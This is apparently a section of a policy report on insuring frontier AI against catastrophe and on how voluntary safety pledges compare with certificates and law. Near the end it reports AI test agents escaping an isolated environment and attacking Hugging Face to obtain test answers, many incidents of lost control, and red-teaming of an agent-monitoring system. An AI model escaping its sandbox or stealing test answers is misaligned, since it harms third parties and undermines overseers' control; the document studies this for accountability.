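Nobody sells cover on this scale, and OpenAI's reported limit is only $300 million. After talking to insurers, Trout expects that a few might sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for about 6% to 10% of the limit per year. He expects the market to fail much past $500 million. The $80 billion in the example is 160 times that, and at 6% of the limit, a policy that large would cost $4.8 billion a year, nearly half of what the developer owns. A law that only required such a policy would therefore stop the developer from operating.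 Proposals for compulsory insurance have to explain where the cover would come from, and many of them borrow from nuclear power.

### How nuclear power got its insurance

In the early days of nuclear power, electricity companies largely refused to build plants without affordable insurance, and insurers did not offer it. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), in *The Price-Anderson Act*, write that it aimed to make sure the public could collect compensation after an accident and to remove a barrier that kept private companies out of the industry. The act capped the industry's liability and set up a way to pay claims below the cap.

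The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, gives the current amounts in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | A pool of insurers | $500 million per site |
| Shared industry layer | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
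| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to about $7.9 million more per reactor |
| Anything above this | Congress decides whether more relief is needed | No fixed amount |

The industry's layers total more than $16 billion. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the private insurance, says the $500 million is a lifetime limit for each site. The average site paid about $1.5 million for this cover in 2025, or 0.3% of the limit.

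Owners pay into the shared layer only after an accident. If an accident caused $3 billion in damage, the pool would pay $500 million and the owners would split the other $2.5 billion, at about $26 million per reactor. As the Congressional Research Service (2025) explains, the share is the same for every large reactor, however well its owner runs it.

Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, limit an owner's payments for this layer to about $24.7 million per reactor in any year for one accident. The owner has to show every year that it could pay, for example with a letter of credit. The NRC can suspend or revoke the licence of an operator whose cover is inadequate.

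The cap leaves part of the original problem unsolved. Unless Congress made the industry pay more, an accident that does $100 billion of harm would cost it no more than one that does $17 billion, and taxpayers or victims would bear the rest.

The system worked well after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who evacuated, and some families returned what they had not spent. The pools eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the private cover then available, so the accident did not test the shared layer.

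### What insurers did for nuclear safety

The nuclear insurers employ nuclear engineers, inspect plants and add surcharges for plants they consider riskier. Trout reports that these surcharges correlate with the NRC's findings and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's inspection body. INPO usually keeps its index private, so the insurers were probably not just copying it.

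This is good evidence that insurers can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones, but weaker evidence that they made plants safer, because the NRC and INPO were also checking the plants. The premiums are also small for a power plant, since even a 50% surcharge on the average premium would cost a site only $750,000 a year.

The nuclear industry also has a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required operators to insure against the cost of cleaning up their own sites, now for at least $1.06 billion each, and only the mutual sells this cover. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, consider the mutual critical to how the industry polices itself. Operators who share losses have a financial reason to object when one of them is careless.

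Insurers may also have judged the danger better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation, whereas a 1975 government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. According to Trout, a 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' estimate more accurate. But the insurers may have had the benefit of hindsight, because the study of their premiums appeared two years after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

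### Where the comparison with AI fails

The nuclear industry's shared layer can raise about $15 billion because operators contribute $158 million for each of 95 reactors. If five frontier developers each paid $158 million, they would raise only $790 million. To raise $15 billion, each would have to pay $3 billion.

A reactor accident also happens in one place, whereas a defect in an AI model can cause losses wherever somebody uses a copy. Trout and colleagues report that three companies' models account for more than 80% of deployments. The developers who had to share the cost might be in financial trouble themselves, because a disaster caused by one model would probably reduce the value of every AI company.

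A developer cannot recall a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, once they have been published or stolen, and anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards that the insurer inspected. By contrast, the operator of a nuclear reactor can shut it down if it is faulty, and an insurer can send engineers to inspect it. A law based on Price-Anderson would have to specify whether the original developer pays for harm caused by such copies of a model. The comparison with reactors is closer for a model that runs only on the developer's own computers, since the developer can monitor it and switch it off.

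The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can enforce its insurance rule by revoking a licence. Frontier developers need no comparable licence in the United States, so a legislature would have to create one or choose another penalty, such as a large daily fine.

### A narrow mandate and an industry mutual

Trout proposes requiring insurance only for the few developers at the frontier, and only against specified catastrophes. Each developer would need perhaps $2 billion or more of cover from an insurer with a high financial rating. The policy could not exclude critical infrastructure failure or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.

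He contrasts this with a broad mandate under which thousands of developers and deployers buy policies of about $100 million covering all sorts of accidents. Insurers would spread their attention over many small customers, offer cheap policies to win business, and wait to learn about the risk from claims. Studies of pollution insurance partly support this argument. In Trout's summary, insurance sometimes made frequent, minor pollution worse, or reduced it only slightly, but seems to have reduced catastrophic pollution such as leaks from storage tanks.

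Trout proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual, like the nuclear industry's, to provide the missing cover. Developers could lend engineers to the mutual, which would help with the shortage of expertise among insurers. If developers refused, the government could make existing insurers sell the cover through a pool. Trout expects this pool to charge more and do less to prevent accidents, so developers would have good reason to choose the mutual.

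He would also prohibit pure captives, which insure only their parent company. If the law allowed them, the largest developers would insure themselves, and smaller developers would have too few partners for a mutual. This is stricter than the nuclear rules, which let a reactor owner use its own resources to show that it can pay.

Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), also recommended changing the liability rules. Developers would pay for the harm from a catastrophe even if they had been careful, nobody else would be liable to the victims, and the law would cap the amount. Clear rules like these make it harder for insurers to save money by arguing about fault, which gives them more reason to prevent accidents.

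A $2 billion limit would have little effect in the example at the start of this section. The $300 million measure would reduce the premium by $10 million, and the developer would gain $60 million a year in total. A pool with a monopoly could still insist on the measure, because the developer could not buy cover elsewhere. But a mutual would be spending its own members' money, and probably would not make one of them pay $300 million to save the others $10 million. Trout's proposal would have more effect if the precaution were cheaper or the limit much higher.

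### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes an alternative to compulsory insurance. If one developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the others would have to pay the rest. Friedman takes the idea from the funds through which American insurers pay the customers of a bankrupt insurer.

If the developer in the example has four rivals with $20 billion each, a $100 billion accident would cost the developer its $10 billion and leave the rivals owing up to $80 billion. The safety measure would save the rivals $400 million a year in expected payments. Each would save only $100 million, so none would buy it alone, but together they could pay for it and still save money. Friedman expects developers to make such agreements, share safety tools and possibly form a mutual insurer. He suggests an exemption from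 competition law to remove any doubt that this cooperation is legal.

Moral hazard is an obvious objection, since a developer might take more risks if its rivals have to pay for the losses. Friedman replies that the developer would have to use up all its own money first, and that further losses would fall on companies that understand the technology and can put pressure on the developer, rather than on the public. This is a good reply as long as rivals can see what the developer is doing, which they may not be able to do if companies guard their research from each other.

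The formula for each rival's share might use its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue. These are easy to measure, but basing payments on them would reward a company more for being small than for being careful. Without a cap on the rivals' payments, one disaster could bankrupt the whole industry. Friedman acknowledges that the plan would have little effect if courts rarely found the first developer liable.

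Gabriel Weil, who favours compulsory liability insurance over letting developers hire their own verifiers, also wants courts to act before a catastrophe happens. According to Trout and colleagues, he would expand punitive damages so that a company pays for a disaster it narrowly avoided. For example, if an AI agent did $10 million of damage to a power grid before engineers stopped it, but had a 1% chance of doing $20 billion of damage, the developer could owe another $200 million. A developer can pay that, whereas the full disaster might bankrupt it. But the court would have to estimate the 1% chance, which is difficult. Other scholars would limit or prohibit punitive damages to make liability easier to insure.

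### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could supply some of the money that insurers won't. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate fund, and the developer pays them a high yearly return. If a defined AI disaster occurs, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money. Otherwise, they get it back.

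The return on the bonds would depend partly on an independent index of how safely each developer operates, so a careful developer would pay less. Regulators could also make the bonds compulsory. The article assumes that investors expect to lose 2% of their money in an average year and demand a return of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, they could support a fund of $350 million to $500 million.

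That would cover at most 0.5% of the $100 billion accident. The incentive is also small, because a developer that pays $10 million a year can save at most that much by improving its score. According to the article, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, but cheaper bonds would still save a developer far less than the $300 million the measure costs.

The bond also needs a clear definition of disaster. A bond that pays only when an AI system cuts off power to a million homes would pay nothing if the system destroyed hospital records. Basing payment on a court's decision would be more accurate, but victims might wait years. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) finds that nobody yet has a suitable measure for AI losses.

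AI Frontiers argues that even a failed bond sale would be informative, because it might show that the danger is greater than developers assumed. The sale could also fail simply because investors did not understand the bond. Trout and colleagues point out that developers know far more about the risk than investors do, so someone would still have to audit the developers.

### Adding the government

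Two plans combine several of these sources of money with government support. *Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes compulsory private insurance for frontier developers, an industry pool, and federal reinsurance for extreme losses. Its pool would pay for recurring, non-catastrophic losses, whereas the nuclear industry's shared layer pays only for very large accidents. By Trout's reasoning, insurance does least to improve safety when losses are frequent. The plan would also leave the most dangerous risks largely with the federal government, so much would depend on the conditions developers had to meet to qualify.

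Trout and colleagues describe a similar stack, in which insurers, a developers' mutual, catastrophe bonds and the government could each cover part of a loss. They expect the mutual to be important because traditional insurers can't supply most of the money. In return for its coverage, the government could ask for concessions such as better security or a yearly fee. It could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of whether a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks, which no private tester could produce.

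Trout's employer, AIUC, led this work, and the contributors include people from insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Many of them would gain from a larger insurance market. The contributors and their employers do not necessarily endorse all of the report.

### Objections

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can price the risk of an individual frontier developer. The uncertainty is enormous. The fair annual premium to cover an $80 billion claim is $800 million if the yearly chance of the claim is 1%, but $8 million if the chance is one in 10,000. Trout replies that a government agency would have the same difficulty, and that insurers can require a precaution without knowing exactly what it is worth.

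Trout adds that insurers price dangers fairly well once they have recognized them. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they included terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra cost. Afterwards, the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. He would therefore require AI insurers to search for new threats. This is a convincing reply to doubts about whether insurers could stay in business, since they could charge every developer a high price. But the safety measure in the example depends on an insurer being able to distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.5% risk, which is harder.

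Another worry is that insurers would lobby to reduce developers' liability. Trout answers that lawyers for injured people lobby too, that courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured, and that a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found that insurers had surprisingly little influence. AI could be different, because a mutual would combine the interests of insurers and developers in one organization. Trout also warns that a monopoly insurer may want to keep industry standards low if companies are liable only for falling below them. That is one reason he prefers liability without fault.

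Critics can also object that a government backstop subsidizes dangerous companies. Trout and colleagues reply that governments already provide an implicit guarantee for free, because they would have to help after a catastrophe, and that making it explicit at least lets them charge for it. They note that Price-Anderson has brought the government a modest net income, but also that the federal programme for terrorism insurance is a pure subsidy, with some evidence that it made companies less careful. The income from Price-Anderson is weak evidence that nuclear companies get no subsidy, because a promise to pay for a rare disaster looks profitable until the disaster happens.

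Compulsory insurance could also keep small companies out of the market. At an annual premium of 6% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million a year, which few start-ups could afford. Trout's mandate applies only to the leading developers, and he suggests that smaller ones could buy less cover if the law were extended to them. But a small company might build a dangerous model for less money than lawmakers expected, and Friedman warns that rules based on a model's size can soon miss such cases. A mutual could also create a barrier if its members refused to insure a new competitor. To prevent this, the law would have to require the mutual to accept any developer that met published safety conditions.

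Some writers fear that private insurers would replace public regulators and that the government would never develop its own expertise. Trout thinks insurers and regulators can support each other, as when insurers lobbied for airbag laws.

Finally, no payment could repair the worst harms, such as human extinction. Supporters value insurance mainly because companies would take precautions to reduce their premiums, and some precautions against an $80 billion accident would also prevent a much worse one. But because an insurer's losses stop at the policy's limit, it has no reason to pay for precautions that work only against extinction. Insurance also does little when nobody can trace the harm to a particular company, for example if terrorists used an unidentified model to help design a virus. Trout accepted in a 2024 paper that compulsory insurance is not a substitute for regulation.

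### What legislatures have done

No legislature appears to have required frontier developers to insure against catastrophes. American politicians have paid more attention to liability than to insurance. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Eastland expects conflicts over who will pay. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for outsiders to sue AI developers.

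A discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 goes further in some respects. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), the draft would let people sue developers for harm without always having to prove carelessness. It would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, which could threaten the liability caps in developers' business terms.

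Proposals like these could lead more developers to buy insurance, but greater liability gives a company little extra reason to prevent a catastrophe if it already couldn't pay for the damage.

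## How these requirements compare with voluntary pledges

The certificates that frontier developers hold barely cover catastrophic risks. Companies have promised to test for these risks, or to stop when a model becomes too dangerous, mostly in voluntary pledges, which each company writes and can change on its own.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies' promises included letting outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, protecting the models from theft, and developing ways to mark AI-generated sound and images. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) looks for evidence that the 16 companies kept these promises.

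The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from its own staff. They then searched what each company had published by the end of 2024, and gave it a point only if the documents showed that it had done what it promised. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

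The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, which a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports fit only the lower figure.) They did best on marking AI-generated content, partly because companies that make no sound or images automatically got the points for those categories. Every company got the point for reporting what its models can do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing safety information with the government.

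A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting and companies can have good reasons not to publish details of their security. Companies with high scores may have already been doing much of what they pledged before they signed. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices already suited the commitments better. The study's firmest finding is that, more than a year after most companies signed, outsiders could confirm only about half of what they had promised. If nobody can tell whether a company has kept a promise, the chance of a penalty for breaking it is close to zero.

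The more recent *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also found wide differences between companies. It gave Anthropic the highest grade for safety and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out the safeguards Anthropic had to have in place at each level of AI capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind.

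On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which omits that commitment. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund call the new version the policy's most significant update so far.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, telling whether a model had crossed a threshold was much harder than the company had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. A longer laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also had ambiguous results. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

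Second, governments had done little about AI safety and had become more interested in competitiveness and growth. Third, a single company may be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. In a report Anthropic cites, the research organization RAND judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its highest safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would betray the policy's purpose.

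The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. In some circumstances, outside experts must review these reports.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments and will now decide for itself whether a model's benefits exceed its risks. But thezvi thinks withdrawing a promise openly is more honest than breaking it silently later.

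Anthropic's reasons are plausible, especially the first. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing would be very expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before it reached the levels where it expected pausing to be that expensive. The withdrawal drew criticism but did not put off investors when Anthropic listed its shares nine months later.

Anthropic's old policy changed what the company did while the cost of following it was moderate. By its own account, Anthropic developed better filters for dangerous chemical and biological content to meet its own rules, and it switched on the stricter safeguards in May 2025. No certifier or insurer had required it to spend money on these safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version.

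### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would do the same.

These requirements would be a large change. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve what METR published.

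Anthropic acted on its pledge within about a month. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted material.

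Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs permission to publish. Reuters earlier reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody who has other significant business with a developer should evaluate it. Accenture has the same reason to be lenient as a verifier that hopes its client will rehire it, and it has more money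 at stake. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and so does an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee receives both sets of reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

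When asked whether the voluntary AI safety accord signed by six tech companies was binding, Trump said, "I think it's morally binding" (CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) reports that the accord sets no consequences for a breach, and quotes law professor Kimberlee Weatherall's objection that companies can "define what counts as safety". The accord appoints no common auditor and sets no testing method, so each company can choose its own. The companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

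The accord still improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, because an outside auditor could find out whether a company had kept its word. Wang and colleagues often couldn't do this from public documents. They recommended that future pledges be precise, fit the companies that sign them, and let the public verify them. But a report that goes to the company's own board doesn't let the public verify anything. The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time".

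### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside organizations:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, to study whether models secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions.
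- Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour.
- Goodfire will help to monitor and correct models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

The terms are mixed. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI also chooses which staff Apollo can interview. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private staff interviews.

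These agreements fall short of Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi notes that the four assessors get no access to OpenAI's internal chat system and none will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired also see the announcement as a retreat from the promise. They may have a grievance against the company, but OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than what METR proposed.

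According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says the pilots support its commitments under the White House accord. That may well be true, because the accord commits it to much less than Altman asked for, but a company that has made two pledges on the same subject can choose to keep the easier one.

Even limited access can be useful. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. But evaluators are also limited by the science of testing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure test results indicate much about behaviour outside the test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

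### How a pledge can become enforceable

A pledge is harder to break when someone outside the company can take legal action over it. Legislatures can make this possible by requiring companies to keep their own promises. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also call for published policies on catastrophic risks. Anthropic says that voluntary policies such as its own helped inform these rules.

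Suppose a developer's policy promises four weeks of outside testing before each release, but the developer secretly does only one. Under SB 53, this breaks the law as well as a promise. The developer can still rewrite its policy to promise one week, because the law leaves most of the policy's content to the company. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness, but outsiders can notice a policy change more easily under SB 53 because it requires companies to publish their policies.

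Consumer-protection law can apply even if no statute mentions AI safety. If a developer advertises four weeks of testing and does one, the advertisement is false, and a state attorney general can sue. Securities law gives investors a similar claim when a company misleads them about something important. For example, shareholders might sue if a listed developer's share price fell after they learned that the company had skipped the testing described in its prospectus. However, directors' and officers' insurance usually pays most of the settlement in such cases, so the executives responsible may lose little.

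All three kinds of law are hardest on companies that make specific promises, because vague promises are difficult to enforce. Lawyers may therefore advise companies to promise less, or to call their promises goals. A law that itself set how long testing must last would avoid this problem.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face shows which of these pressures can affect a frontier developer in practice. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the test answers, and said they had accessed five customer datasets.

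Few outside requirements applied. Connecticut's and California's systems for licensed verification were not yet running, and no law required OpenAI to insure against such an incident. OpenAI was apparently not a B Corp. AIUC-1 covers agents in use, not experimental models that a company is testing internally.

OpenAI advertises an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but it is unclear from the stated scope whether the certificate covers unreleased models during testing. Even if it does, OpenAI could fail to isolate a test, correct the lapse, and keep the certificate.

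An insurer could have asked harder questions at the next renewal or disputed a claim, but such negotiations usually stay private, so the public learns little from them. Neither a certifier nor an insurer could have ordered OpenAI to stop its tests.

OpenAI made some changes voluntarily. In its report of 26 August, it said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. It also let two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit work on site. Mother Jones reports that they had only six days there in total and so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human's. In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model over safety concerns, according to a BBC report cited by MercoPress.

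OpenAI also had to decide how soon to resume training and testing the same models when it had fixed only some of the problems. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over the company's restructuring, argues that the safety commitments OpenAI gave the attorneys general of California and Delaware cover this kind of decision. If so, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation is accountable for it.

The strongest outside response came from California, where Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. He accuses the company of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safety practices. He also accuses it of creating a public nuisance, a claim that doesn't depend on any promise by OpenAI.

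According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the company reported these incidents itself, that they are not confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has investigated the incident openly (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

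If the complaint's numbers are right, the state learned of at least 50 incidents that the public didn't know about. Unlike certifiers and invited evaluators, officials can issue subpoenas, which a company can't lawfully refuse just to keep embarrassing facts private.

The financial penalty is hard to predict. California wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every proven violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be

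80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which OpenAI would barely notice. If it counted a million misled customers, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models might matter more than either, because the company could not rewrite it as it can rewrite a pledge. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes such changes as the aim of the suit. But any order would come long after the breach.

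### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who writes the content? | Who checks? | What does the company lose on failure? | How cheaply can it leave? | Does it reach catastrophic risks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and the IEC write the process, and the company sets its own risk criteria | A certifier the company chooses and pays | The certificate, and any customers who require it | Cheaply, unless customers insist on it | Only as far as the company's own criteria do |
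| AIUC-1 | AIUC, with outside contributors | AIUC's tests and an auditor the company chooses | The certificate, and possibly insurance | Cheaply, unless customers insist on it | Barely: it accepts the model developer's own weapons tests |
| B Corp | B Lab | An auditor from one of two outside firms | The logo | Cheaply, though changes to the company's articles remain | Barely |
| Insurance conditions | The insurer, under pressure from competitors and brokers | The insurer, often only after a claim | Payment of the claim, or renewal | Cheaply for a frontier developer, but often not for a deployer | Only losses up to the limit |
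| Licensed verification, as in Connecticut | Verifiers, with state approval | A verifier the company chooses and pays | Modest help in court | Cheaply, because it is voluntary | It can, if the verifier's plan includes them |
| Compulsory insurance, as proposed | Lawmakers set the cover, and insurers set conditions | An insurer, or a mutual owned by developers | Cover, and possibly the right to operate | Only by giving up the activity that needs cover | Yes, up to the limit |
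| Voluntary pledges | The company | The company, or evaluators it lets in | Reputation, and sometimes a lawsuit | By rewriting the pledge | Often, including promises to pause |

### What pledges do better

Pledges cover dangers that most certificates leave out. In its first policy, Anthropic specified what it had to do before training a more dangerous model. Three months later, ISO and the IEC published a standard that contains no capability thresholds, and no certificate now available to frontier developers requires them to pause.

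Companies can also make and carry out pledges quickly. METR's staff were working inside Anthropic about a month after the company's promise, whereas Connecticut's law on licensed verification takes effect more than a year after it passed. When a new danger appears, a company can add it to its policy the same week. But this flexibility also let Anthropic remove its promise to pause by publishing a new document.

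Defenders of pledges can add that outsiders tend to require what they can easily check. An auditor can count test reports, and Munich Re can measure how often a model misvalues a house, but neither can easily tell whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. If a certifier had been in charge of Anthropic's old thresholds, it would have faced the same ambiguous evidence and might have replaced the thresholds with something measurable but less important.

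This is a good reason not to expect too much of certifiers, but a weaker reason to leave the decision to the company. When the evidence is unclear, somebody has to decide whether to act as though the danger is real. Anthropic says it acted as though it was, and added the safeguards. But as caution gets more expensive, a company that would lose billions by pausing has a growing incentive to read unclear evidence favourably, an incentive that an independent outsider would not have.

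Companies can also favor easy measures under voluntary pledges. In the study by Wang and colleagues, every company had published its models' capabilities, but most showed no evidence of protecting the models from theft.

### What competition does to both

Anthropic's second and third reasons for dropping its promise apply to outside requirements too. A developer whose rivals avoid the cost of strict certification will be tempted to give up its own certificate. Voluntary certification is therefore only somewhat more durable than a pledge, unless leaving would lose the developer substantial business from customers. A rule that binds all frontier developers removes much of this pressure. The White House accord covers several rivals, but the first company to break it faces no set penalty.

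Outsiders can also make a pledge harder to drop by writing its terms into a contract. Suppose a bank signs a three-year contract that requires a developer to keep the testing promised in its current safety policy. If the developer later revises the policy to cut testing from four weeks to one, it must still test for four weeks under the contract. An insurer could make the same testing a condition of coverage.

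This would probably work better for testing than for pausing. The bank benefits from the four weeks of testing because it wants the model it buys to be reliable. It has much less reason to insist that the developer hold back its next model, especially if the bank hopes to use that model and most of the danger falls on other people.
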